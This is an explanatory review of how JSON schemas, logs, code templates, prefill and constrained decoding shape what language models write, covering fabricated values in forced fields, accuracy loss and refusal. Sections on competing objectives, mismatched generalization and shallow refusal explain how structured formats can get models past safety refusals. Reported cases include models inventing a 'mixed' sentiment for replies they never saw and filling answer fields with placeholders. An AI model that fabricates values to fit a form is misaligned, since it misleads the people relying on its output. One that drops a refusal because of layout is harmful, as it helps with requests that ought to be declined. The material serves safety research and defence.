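# How Structured Formats Such as JSON, Logs and Code Templates Steer Language-Model Completions

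## What format steering is and where it acts

Format steering means changing what a language model writes by changing the layout of the prompt or of the required answer, without changing the request itself. The layout may be a JSON record, a server log, a half-written program or a fixed list of options. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gives a harmless example. Models received a social-media post that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and a question about how people had reacted. In prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always said there was no reply data. When it had to answer the same question about the same post in a form with a required "sentiment" field and no way to mark the answer as unknown, it reported that opinion was "mixed".

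### From documents to chat

A language model works on tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines as small units of text such as a word or a piece of a word. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program called the decoder picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Each prediction depends on all the text so far, including headings, brackets and line breaks.

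The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of documents, including essays, forum posts, code, server logs and JSON files. Each kind of document follows its own patterns. An essayist can stop to admit that a figure is unknown, whereas a log line that already has a timestamp and sensor name nearly always continues with a reading.

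Before chat models existed, people used those habits to get answers out of a pretrained model by writing the start of a document that the answer would complete. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, using French-to-English translation. A plain instruction followed by a French sentence often failed because the model continued with another French sentence. Sometimes it produced blanks or underscores, as on a student worksheet. A bare layout worked better, with `French:` and the sentence on one line and `English:` on the next. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, this layout scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 18.7 for OpenAI's original prompt when neither contained worked examples. It also beat the original prompt with ten examples (27.9), though on the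 smaller version the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher. Reynolds and McDonell explained that the model predicts how any writer might continue the text, rather than how one particular writer would. A good prompt therefore has to rule out unwanted continuations, and layout can do that more firmly than an instruction.

Chat models still work by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, calls this the critical insight for understanding them. Developers train a pretrained model further on conversations, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and who it is from. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into that marked-up sequence. Ordinary chat is therefore a format too, and the assistant learned most of its behavior in it. Two chat models built on the same pretrained model can use different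 marks, and each would do drastically worse with the other's. If the mark that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, once had customers send a single string of text with labels for the human and the assistant, ending on the assistant's label. Its current interface takes a list of messages and hides the string.

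Those manners include refusing harmful requests, which is part of what safety training teaches a model after pretraining. Under the Model Spec, a model should follow its instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as is safe. The document also ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's root-level rules, then its system messages, then instructions from the developer who builds an application on the model, and finally those from the user. An instruction about layout comes from a developer or a user, so under these rules it can never lift a root-level prohibition. Whether a trained model behaves that way in every layout has to be tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

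### Fields, schemas and tool calls

JSON is a plain-text notation for data that puts each value next to the name of its field. Programs exchange a great deal of data this way, and an application can read a JSON reply without interpreting prose. A schema is a formal description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. A developer guide from OpenAI gives the example of a weather lookup with two required fields. The "location" field accepts any string of text, while "unit" is an enum, a field whose value must come from a fixed list, in this case F or C.

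The difference between the two fields matters a good deal for honesty. A model that does not know the location can write "not stated" in the text field, but it has no such option in a unit field that accepts only F or C. The developer can add an escape value, a legal value that lets the model decline within the schema. The guide shows how to do this by allowing null for "unit". Developers have to add escape values deliberately, because OpenAI's enforced schemas make them mark every field as required, so the model cannot leave one out.

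Field order also matters. OpenAI's service generates fields in the order the schema lists them. If a "verdict" field precedes an "explanation" field, the model produces the verdict first and then writes an explanation to fit it.

A tool call is also a form that the model fills in, but a program acts on what the model writes. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are programs it can use, such as a web browser or a calendar. To use one, the model writes a structured message, usually in JSON, that names the function to run and fills in its arguments. The program runs, and its output is added to the conversation as a new message. If the model invents a value, the program can take the wrong action, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

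### Four places where layout acts

Layout can enter at four points between a request and its reply.

| Where the layout acts | A harmless example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A list of temperature readings whose last line stops after the timestamp | The user who pastes the text, or the developer whose application wraps it |
| A requested output layout | "Summarize this review as JSON, with fields for product and price" | The user or the developer, in the wording of the prompt |
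| An output layout that the decoder enforces | A temperature unit that can only come out as F or C | The developer supplies the schema; the company or person running the model enforces it |
| A prefill | A reply that already begins with an opening brace | The developer, where the model's provider allows it, or anyone running a downloadable model |

Here, the user is the person who types into a finished product, and the developer is whoever built it on someone else's model. Anthropic calls the developer the "operator". Users can shape the input and ask for a layout, but they can rarely set the schema or the start of the reply.

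The layout of the input can steer a completion even when nobody requests a format. Given a Python function with a name and a comment reading "convert Fahrenheit to Celsius", but no body, a model is likely to write the body. Under the Model Spec, quoted text, tool outputs and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority as instructions by default. They are still tokens in the sequence, though, so the next prediction depends on them.

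A model can ignore a request for a particular layout. It can answer in prose, add a warning above the JSON, or put a refusal where the data should go. These replies may crash the developer's program, so companies that sell access to models also offer ways to enforce the layout. OpenAI offers two, the older of which, JSON mode, guarantees only that the reply is valid JSON. The newer one, Structured Outputs, also makes the reply follow the developer's schema.

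Enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the service compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are legal, and uses it to limit what the model can produce. At each step, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a legal reply and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then samples each legal token t with probability p(t)/S, where p(t) is the model's original probability for t and S is the total probability of all legal tokens.

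Suppose that at the "sentiment" field a model puts 95% of its probability on words that would begin an admission of ignorance, 3% on "mixed", and 1% each on "positive" and "negative". If only the three labels are legal, S is 0.05. The decoder discards the 95%, so "mixed" comes out 60% of the time. The finished record looks the same as one from a model that gave "mixed" a 60% probability from the start.

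Real services don't follow the arithmetic exactly, partly because most of them still let the model refuse. Anthropic's version also automatically adds an instruction explaining the expected format, so it both requests and enforces that format. Comparing its output with free prose therefore mixes the effects of the instruction and the enforcement. To separate them, an experimenter has to run a model locally, where the decoder can enforce a grammar that the prompt never mentions. Anthropic's grammar applies only to the final answer, so the model can reason in free text before producing the formatted answer.

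Prefill is the most direct of the four. The developer writes the first few characters of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. An older guide from Anthropic demonstrates it on an advertisement for a smart-home device. Without a prefill, Claude wrote a sentence before the JSON and explained afterward what it had extracted. When the reply was prefilled with an opening brace, Claude went straight to the name, size, price and color. No decoder blocked other output, so the model could still have closed the brace and written a paragraph, but very few documents that open with a brace continue that way.

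How far developers can use these levers depends on the provider and has been changing. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject a prefilled reply, while earlier ones still accept it. For developers who had used prefill to get JSON, Anthropic now recommends asking for the structure outright or enforcing a schema, which moves the layout to a different row of the table. Developers could also once force Claude to answer with only a tool call. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model returns an error if they try, although they can still require the contents of a call to follow a schema. These restrictions don't apply to people who download a model and run it themselves. Hugging Face provides prefill as an ordinary option and recommends it for getting a model to follow instructions more accurately.

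### Three things a format may draw out

"The format changed the answer" can mean at least three different things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

The mildest effect is that the format lowers the model's accuracy on questions it can answer correctly in free prose. Reynolds and McDonell proposed an early explanation. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model gets a single pass of computation to reach it, whereas working through the steps first gives it something like scratch paper. They suspected that this partly explained why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of a multiple-choice exam. The change in accuracy is easy to measure with an answer key. A format can also improve answers, as the French and English labels did for GPT-3's translations.

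A format may also lead a model to give an answer it has no grounds for, as with the unseen replies. The input lacks the information the form requires, so the only correct response is to decline. The failure has little to do with ability, because a model that reports having no data when it answers in prose can already recognize that the data is missing. OpenAI warns customers that its models will always try to fit the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. An ordinary answer key can't measure this problem, so a researcher has to construct inputs known to lack the evidence and then calculate the fabrication rate, the share of replies that assert something anyway.

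The most serious possibility is that a structured format gets a model to give harmful help it would otherwise have refused. To test this, researchers can compare the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get substantive help, with the rate for the same requests in ordinary prose. Compliance is harder to score than fabrication because a reply can fill in every field of a form and still contain nothing useful, so a person or another model has to judge the content. Developers' use of prefill hints that layout can affect refusals. Anthropic lists avoiding "unnecessary refusals", where Claude turned down a request it should have accepted, among the things developers used prefill for. This suggests that developers found the technique useful, but it doesn't show how often it worked or what happens with requests that a model is right to refuse.

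This kind of failure can't be inferred from the milder ones. A model that makes up a sentiment for an empty thread has broken no prohibition, and its training may have rewarded it for completing forms. When the request is harmful, safety training counteracts that tendency, and only experiments on harmful requests can show which has the stronger effect.

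## Theories of why layout changes what a model says

Format steering has at least five proposed explanations, which call for different fixes. Document continuation, competing objectives, mismatched generalization and shallow refusal concern why a model assigns the probabilities it does, while removal of options concerns how the decoder uses those probabilities. More than one explanation can apply to the same reply, so researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and checking which explanation predicted the result.

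### Document continuation

The simplest explanation needs nothing beyond the habits of pretraining: in most logs and tables, a run of consistent records leads to another record of the same kind. Here is an invented temperature log that breaks off in its last line:

```
08:00  greenhouse-2  temp_c=18.4
09:00  greenhouse-2  temp_c=19.1
10:00  greenhouse-2  temp_c=20.3
11:00  greenhouse-2  temp_c=
```

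The likeliest next text is a number a little above 20.3. No thermometer supplied it, but as a prediction about logs it is a good one. A half-filled Python dictionary works the same way:

```
chair = {
    "material": "oak",
    "height_cm": 92,
    "weight_kg":
```

Python's grammar requires a value after the last colon, and the two filled fields suggest that whoever wrote this had the chair's measurements, so a model will probably write a plausible weight. `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, would be just as valid, but it is rarer in dictionaries like this one. Context can make a missing-value marker more likely. If several earlier lines of the log had read `temp_c=NA`, "NA" would become a likely ending for the last line too.

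Researchers know part of the mechanism behind this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the induction head, a small circuit that completes repeating patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first records which token came before each position. The second uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. The original evidence came from a two-layer toy model, and the evidence that large models depend on the same circuit is mostly behavioral. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words and their meanings. When they disabled the token-copying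 kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

Copying explains well why the log's sensor name, label and equals sign recur, but not a reading of 21.2, which appears nowhere earlier in the log. To produce that number, the model has to draw on what it learned about how temperatures rise through a morning.

Chat training leaves this habit largely in place. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markup. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the JSON of a Jupyter notebook (a file that mixes code and text), down to the Python version number, instead of writing a poem. Something similar can happen inside a chat. When the user's entire message was the word "prompt" in curly braces, a placeholder in code, Claude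 Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, the Assistant's habits, such as admitting ignorance, are less likely to appear in a text that has no assistant in it.

The same essay has evidence against taking this too far, because safety training evidently affects some text outside the assistant's own turn. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would choose between a dice-probability problem and a task the model strongly prefers to avoid. It wrote the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The trained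 models also resisted continuing certain extremely harmful documents, even when nothing marked the text as a chat.

A model's tendency to continue the document should therefore be strongest where nothing opposes it, as in the greenhouse example, and weakest where the content is flagrantly harmful. It should also grow with the number of consistent records and appear without any instruction about format. It should shrink when earlier records openly show missing data.

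### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that these goals can conflict, so that some prompts leave the model no reply that does well on all three. Wei and colleagues designed prompts around this conflict and the mismatch described below, and these got past the refusals of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 more often than prompts users had found by trial and error.

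A request for JSON can unintentionally create the conflict. The formatting instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. A model that has no data for a field can break the instruction by saying so in prose, or follow it by filling in the field with an unfounded guess.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training had in effect made keeping to the format worth 3 points and being honest worth 2. A fabricated value in the right format would score 3 and an honest reply in prose would score 2, so the model would fabricate. An escape value would score 5 because it is both honest and in the right format, and the developer can add one without changing the model's priorities. No model keeps score this explicitly, but the example shows why escape values should help so much if this explanation is right. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) similarly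 suggests that deployed systems may add to the pressure to complete the task when they lack a valid state such as "refuse" or "escalate to human review".

Usman argues that developers train schema compliance as a hard constraint, and points out that vendors advertise 100% adherence. This is an inference from marketing and model behavior, since training records aren't public. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that disabling the attention heads that pick the answer letter on multiple-choice questions made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to refuse, which suggests that following the format and refusing compete inside that model.

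Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't remove the conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. A developer would have to change the rewards, for example by giving credit for refusals written in the required format. Usman suggests training the model to return a machine-readable refusal whenever it can't fill a required field honestly.

If competing objectives are the main cause, asking for a format should be enough to produce the effect, and enforcing it should add little. The wording of the request should also matter. "Reply only with JSON" should produce more fabrication than the same schema followed by "or say in a sentence why you can't". An experimenter can test this by changing only the prompt.

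### Mismatched generalization

A model's training to refuse may not activate at all in some formats, whereas the competing-objectives explanation assumes that it is active but outweighed. Wei and colleagues observe that pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model can be competent in a form of writing in which it was never trained to refuse. They give unusual output formats, including JSON, as one example.

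That was a fair description of JSON in 2023. Structured output has since become a standard product, so developers have had good reason to include it in safety training, though outsiders can seldom check whether they did. The general problem remains. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text don't always carry over when the same model controls a robot. The study used one wording per task and few trials per condition, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

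A model that refuses a harmful request in one format may comply in another, either because it fails to detect the harm or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) draws this distinction from a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Developers need more or better safety data to fix the first failure, while the second requires repairing the link between detecting harm and refusing. The refusal rate falls in both cases, so developers can't use it to determine which failure occurred.

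There is some evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found one internal direction that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks refusal in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A change of format could therefore disrupt refusal while leaving recognition of harm intact, but this result doesn't show whether JSON has that effect.

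The same distinction applies to missing data. A model that reports "mixed" sentiment for replies it has never seen may have failed to detect that they were missing, or detected it and filled in the field anyway. Letting the model reason in free text before it writes the JSON can hint at which happened. If the model's reasoning includes the fact that there are no replies and it still writes "mixed", it had detected that they were missing.

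Mismatched generalization, unlike competing objectives, predicts that rare formats should weaken refusals more than common ones when the instructions are equally strict. It also predicts that training in the affected format should help, though the gain may not spread to other formats. But in a pilot experiment in *When Choices Become Risks*, training only on refusals in one multiple-choice format initially made the model refuse many harmless questions in that format too, apparently because it had learned to treat the layout as a sign of harm. Training data therefore have to teach the model to distinguish harmful content from its format.

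Wei and colleagues argue that larger scale could make the mismatch worse, because a more capable model can follow requests in more forms, and safety training has to cover all of them. They call this goal "safety-capability parity".

### Shallow refusal

A refusal in prose usually begins with "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's behavior mainly in those first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why.

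They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that once a reply has gone some distance in one direction, the model becomes confident about how it continues. In their idealized version, for any small number ε there is a position in the reply after which the pretrained model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. For example, even a model without safety training can finish a sentence that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't".

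This matters because training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. In ordinary supervised training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The slope of that loss with respect to the token's raw score, the number the model computes before converting scores to probabilities, is p − 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The slope then has a size of 0.95, so training pushes the word's score up strongly. Twenty tokens later, the model may already give the correct word 0.99, which reduces the slope to 0.01, so nearly all the learning goes into the opening.

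Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, at the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at late positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its parameters. The result covers both supervised training and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off. The theory assumes a level near 1, but Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways. Later tokens in a refusal must therefore get some training, though less than the early ones.

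A JSON reply begins with a brace and then a field name, so it skips the words with which a shallow refusal would start. After that, the model's preference for consistency makes it less likely to decline. Marks and colleagues write that once a reply opens compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. A brace is weaker evidence of compliance than an explicit "yes", because it shows only that some kind of data will follow, not whether the data will help with this particular request.

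If refusal is shallow, a prefilled brace should have nearly as much effect as a fully enforced schema, and a free-text field at the start of the record should undo much of that effect. An escape value should also work better in the first field than in the last. These predictions depend on the model, because training can change how deep refusal goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that kept suppressing unsafe text well past the opening tokens. The theory also explains less about missing data than about harmful requests, because a model can admit that it lacks a figure at any point in a reply, and often does so halfway through.

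### Removal of options

Under the other explanations, the model can still decline, even if it seldom does. Constrained decoding can make declining impossible because it samples only tokens that the format allows. It draws each allowed token t with probability p(t)/S, where p(t) is the token's original probability and S is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens.

The second column below shows the model's probabilities just before it writes the "sentiment" value for the post whose replies it can't see. The numbers are invented for the example, which treats each label as a single token.

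| What could come next | Model's probability | After masking, three labels legal | After masking, escape value also legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that begin "there is no data", in any wording except the escape value | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| The escape value "insufficient_evidence" | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "mixed" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "positive" | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

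The model puts a total probability of 0.96 on some way of saying that it has no data. When only the three labels are legal, the legal total is 0.04, and dividing by it turns 0.02 into 0.50 and each 0.01 into 0.25. Adding the escape value raises the legal total to 0.05, so the escape value comes out one time in five, and the record still contains a made-up sentiment the other four times. The 0.95 on other wordings doesn't pass to the escape value, even though they mean the same thing, because the decoder compares only tokens.

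Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem for multiple-choice questions. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so the listed wording can score lower than a worse answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this for each option by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all wordings of the idea. For the escape value above, that is 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95. According to the paper, the competition can't change the top answer when the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Here the two figures are 0.95 and 0.01, so the condition isn't met, and "Mixed" comes out on top even though the model put nearly all its probability on having no data.

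An escape value should do better than this in practice, because the prompt usually lists the legal values. If "insufficient_evidence" is on that list, the model may move most of the 0.96 there, leaving little for masking to remove. The formula therefore makes a testable prediction that an escape value the decoder permits but the prompt never mentions should help much less than one the prompt explains. By this reasoning, Usman's advice to put an escape value in every required enum is sound, provided the prompt mentions the value.

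### Masking and the model's own distribution

Masking also has a subtler effect that is easy to confuse with the removal of options. If we take every complete output a model might write, discard the invalid ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, we get the model's own distribution over valid outputs. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution directly, by letting the model answer freely and retrying whenever a reply breaks the schema. With the three sentiment labels, only 4% of attempts would fit, so getting a valid reply would take 25 attempts on average. A developer would notice the failed attempts, whereas masking produces a valid record on the first attempt.

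The two methods can also give different answers. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show that to match the model's own distribution, the decoder has to weight each token's probability, p(t), by c(t), the chance that the model, left alone after writing t, would finish with a valid output. The correct probability is p(t) × c(t), divided by the sum of that product over all tokens. Masking replaces c(t) with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable.

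*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar for strings of five binary digits to show how masking invalid tokens can distort a model's distribution. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must be all 0s. That makes 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. If a model gives both digits equal probability at every step, 00000 has a probability of 1/17 among the valid strings. Under masking, the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so the probability of 00000 rises to 1/2.

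Park and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time when masking enforced this grammar. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to masking keeping the start of an output even when its most probable continuations are all errors, which makes improbable outputs common.

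A more faithful decoder would not have fixed the sentiment field with three single-token labels. Each label leads to a valid record in the same way, so c(t) is equal for all three, and both methods give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A decoder can only choose among valid records, and none of them contains the honest answer.

The spelling of an escape value affects how often masking produces it. Suppose the developer names it "there_is_no_data", and it begins with the same token, "there", as the sentence the model would most likely write without constraints. The complete escape value still has a probability of only 0.01, so its share of the model's own distribution over valid outputs is still 0.20. Under masking, however, the decoder picks "there" 96% of the time, because that token has a probability of 0.96 and is now legal. The decoder must then complete the escape value, since no other continuation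 is legal. The distortion that spoiled Mixtral's binary strings would here produce an accurate record almost every time.

These numbers are invented too, and real tokenizers may split the two phrases differently. Still, the example shows that matching the model's distribution and getting an honest record are different goals. Özgü and colleagues built a correction that brings masking much closer to the model's own distribution and adds at most a quarter to the running time. Applied perfectly to this example, such a correction would cut the rate of honest records from 96% to 20%. A decoder can never restore an answer that the schema leaves out.

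### How to tell the explanations apart

The cleanest comparison keeps the prompt fixed and switches enforcement on and off. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) does this to separate the harm caused by asking for a format from the harm caused by enforcing it. If the effect appears even with enforcement off, the removal of options can't be its only cause.

Anyone who can run the model locally can also check how much the decoder changed the answer by adding up the probabilities the model gave the legal tokens at the critical field. If the total is close to 1, the decoder changed almost nothing, and the prompt or the model's training had already moved the probability toward a filled-in answer. If it is close to 0, the decoder forced a token that the model was unlikely to produce. In the greenhouse log, the total would probably be near 1 under a rule that only numbers may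 follow the equals sign, because document continuation had already made a number likely there.

In the table, "training in the format" means further training on examples of when to decline, and when to answer, in that layout.

| Explanation | Does an escape value help? | Does enforcement add to a mere request? | Does training in the format help? | Does the opening matter most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
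| Document continuation | A little; more if earlier records already use it | Hardly | Yes, by changing what usually comes next in such records | No; the number of consistent records matters more |
| Competing objectives | Yes, a great deal, because it satisfies both goals | Hardly; the instruction creates the conflict | Yes, if it rewards declining inside the format | Partly; a reply that has started to comply tends to continue |
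| Mismatched generalization | Only if the model recognizes, in that format, that it should decline | No | Yes, more than anything else, though other formats may not benefit | No |
| Shallow refusal | Yes, if it comes early in the record | Yes, if it fixes the first tokens; a prefill should do about as much | Yes, if it also teaches the model to decline later in a reply | Yes |
| Removal of options | Yes, as far as the model gives probability to that exact value | Yes; the whole effect comes from enforcement | Only if the schema contains a legal way to decline | No; it matters where the closed field is |

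## Experiments on ordinary tasks: how far format alone moves accuracy

A model has no reason to refuse a math problem or a science quiz question, and the question contains everything needed to answer it. If a model's scores on the same questions reliably differ between two layouts, and nothing else differs, the layout must be the cause. Such tests are therefore good evidence that format affects accuracy, though not that it weakens refusals.

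### Early experiments

The first large experiments changed little more than the punctuation, spacing and capital letters in prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar of equivalent prompt formats, in which "Answer:" might become "ANSWER:" or move to a new line. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Part of this gap came from the scoring, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* They tested Gemma-2 on science questions with twelve prompt templates. When they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had a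 second model compare the written answers with the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues had mostly scored answers by probability, so their figures probably overstate how often layout changes the answer a model would write.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same instructions in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON across four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, one version of GPT-4 scored 76.2% with a plain-text prompt and 21.95% with a JSON one. But both versions of GPT-3.5 did best with JSON, and a newer GPT-4 scored between 82.9% and 86.6% in every format, so JSON prompts can't simply be harder to understand. The JSON prompt may have led the older GPT-4 to wrap its code in a way the test couldn't run, in which case the low score would have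 little to do with programming ability.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested restrictions on the format of the reply. They tended to hurt reasoning but sometimes helped classification, perhaps because a short list of labels leaves less room for error. When the prompt specified a JSON schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 76.0% to 49.3%, although nearly all its replies were valid JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies to these problems failed to parse. On a word puzzle in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Later studies confirmed that smaller models often reason less accurately in a required format, but most attributed less of the loss to the decoder.

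### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In most of Tam and colleagues' reasoning tests, models did worse in JSON mode than when simply asked for JSON, which suggested that enforcing the format might be lowering accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested this possibility on six open-weight models and four closed ones, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

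Each model did the task under three conditions: with no mention of format, with a prompt requesting a format, and with the same prompt while the decoder enforced that format. When the prompt included both the grammar and worked examples, requesting the format lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement without a request was not tested because it produced incoherent text, so the 1.6-point drop applies only to models that have been told which format to use.

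Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even when the reply broke the format. For the math problems, they also replaced a rule-based scorer with a judge model because the rules missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. That change alone reduced the average measured drop in math accuracy from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Testing the six open-weight models on three reasoning tasks in four formats, each with and without enforcement, gave 144 comparisons with free answers. Accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount in 76 of them, and in 72 of those it was lower with the format. Of these 72 losses, 40 were in math, 26 in the puzzles and 6 in the science questions. The table shows each model's average over the three reasoning tasks and every version of the format-requesting prompt.

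| Model | Accuracy in free prose (%) | Change when the prompt requests a format (points) | Change when the decoder also enforces it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
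| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the open-weight models, enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. But the format always allowed the correct answer here, so the result doesn't apply to forms that leave out the honest answer.

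The three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format, and they often improved on the logic puzzles. However, GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the decoder enforced any format other than JSON. Its math accuracy fell by 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX. Instead of doing the calculation, it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON and that the skill didn't generalize to other grammars. If so, this is mismatched generalization affecting ability rather than safety.

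Formatting also hurt writing quality. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when the prompt asked for LaTeX. Removing the markup before judging increased the loss to 7.8 points, so the judge wasn't just penalizing the look of LaTeX.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If models reason less accurately while also formatting their answers, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues had each open-weight model answer freely and then convert its own answer in a second call. This significantly raised accuracy over single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Having the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving one formatted reply helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy on the reasoning tasks, but only the second call helped much with writing.

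Undoing the harm of formatting can't explain all of the gain, because Qwen3-8B's converted answers to the science questions were 7 points more accurate than the free answers they came from. The second call probably also turned some unfinished or hard-to-score answers into ones that could be marked correct.

Changes in length may explain part of the original loss. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free replies to the same questions. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. The losses in shortened replies fit Reynolds and McDonell's idea that written reasoning serves as scratch paper.

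### Disagreement about enforcement

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also trace most of the loss to the prompt, but they found that enforcing the format generally helps. Across eleven open-weight models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They also prove that if the model has finished reasoning and the format allows the correct answer, masking can't lower that answer's probability, because it removes only wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover reasoning written under the constraint, where masking might divert the model from good reasoning.

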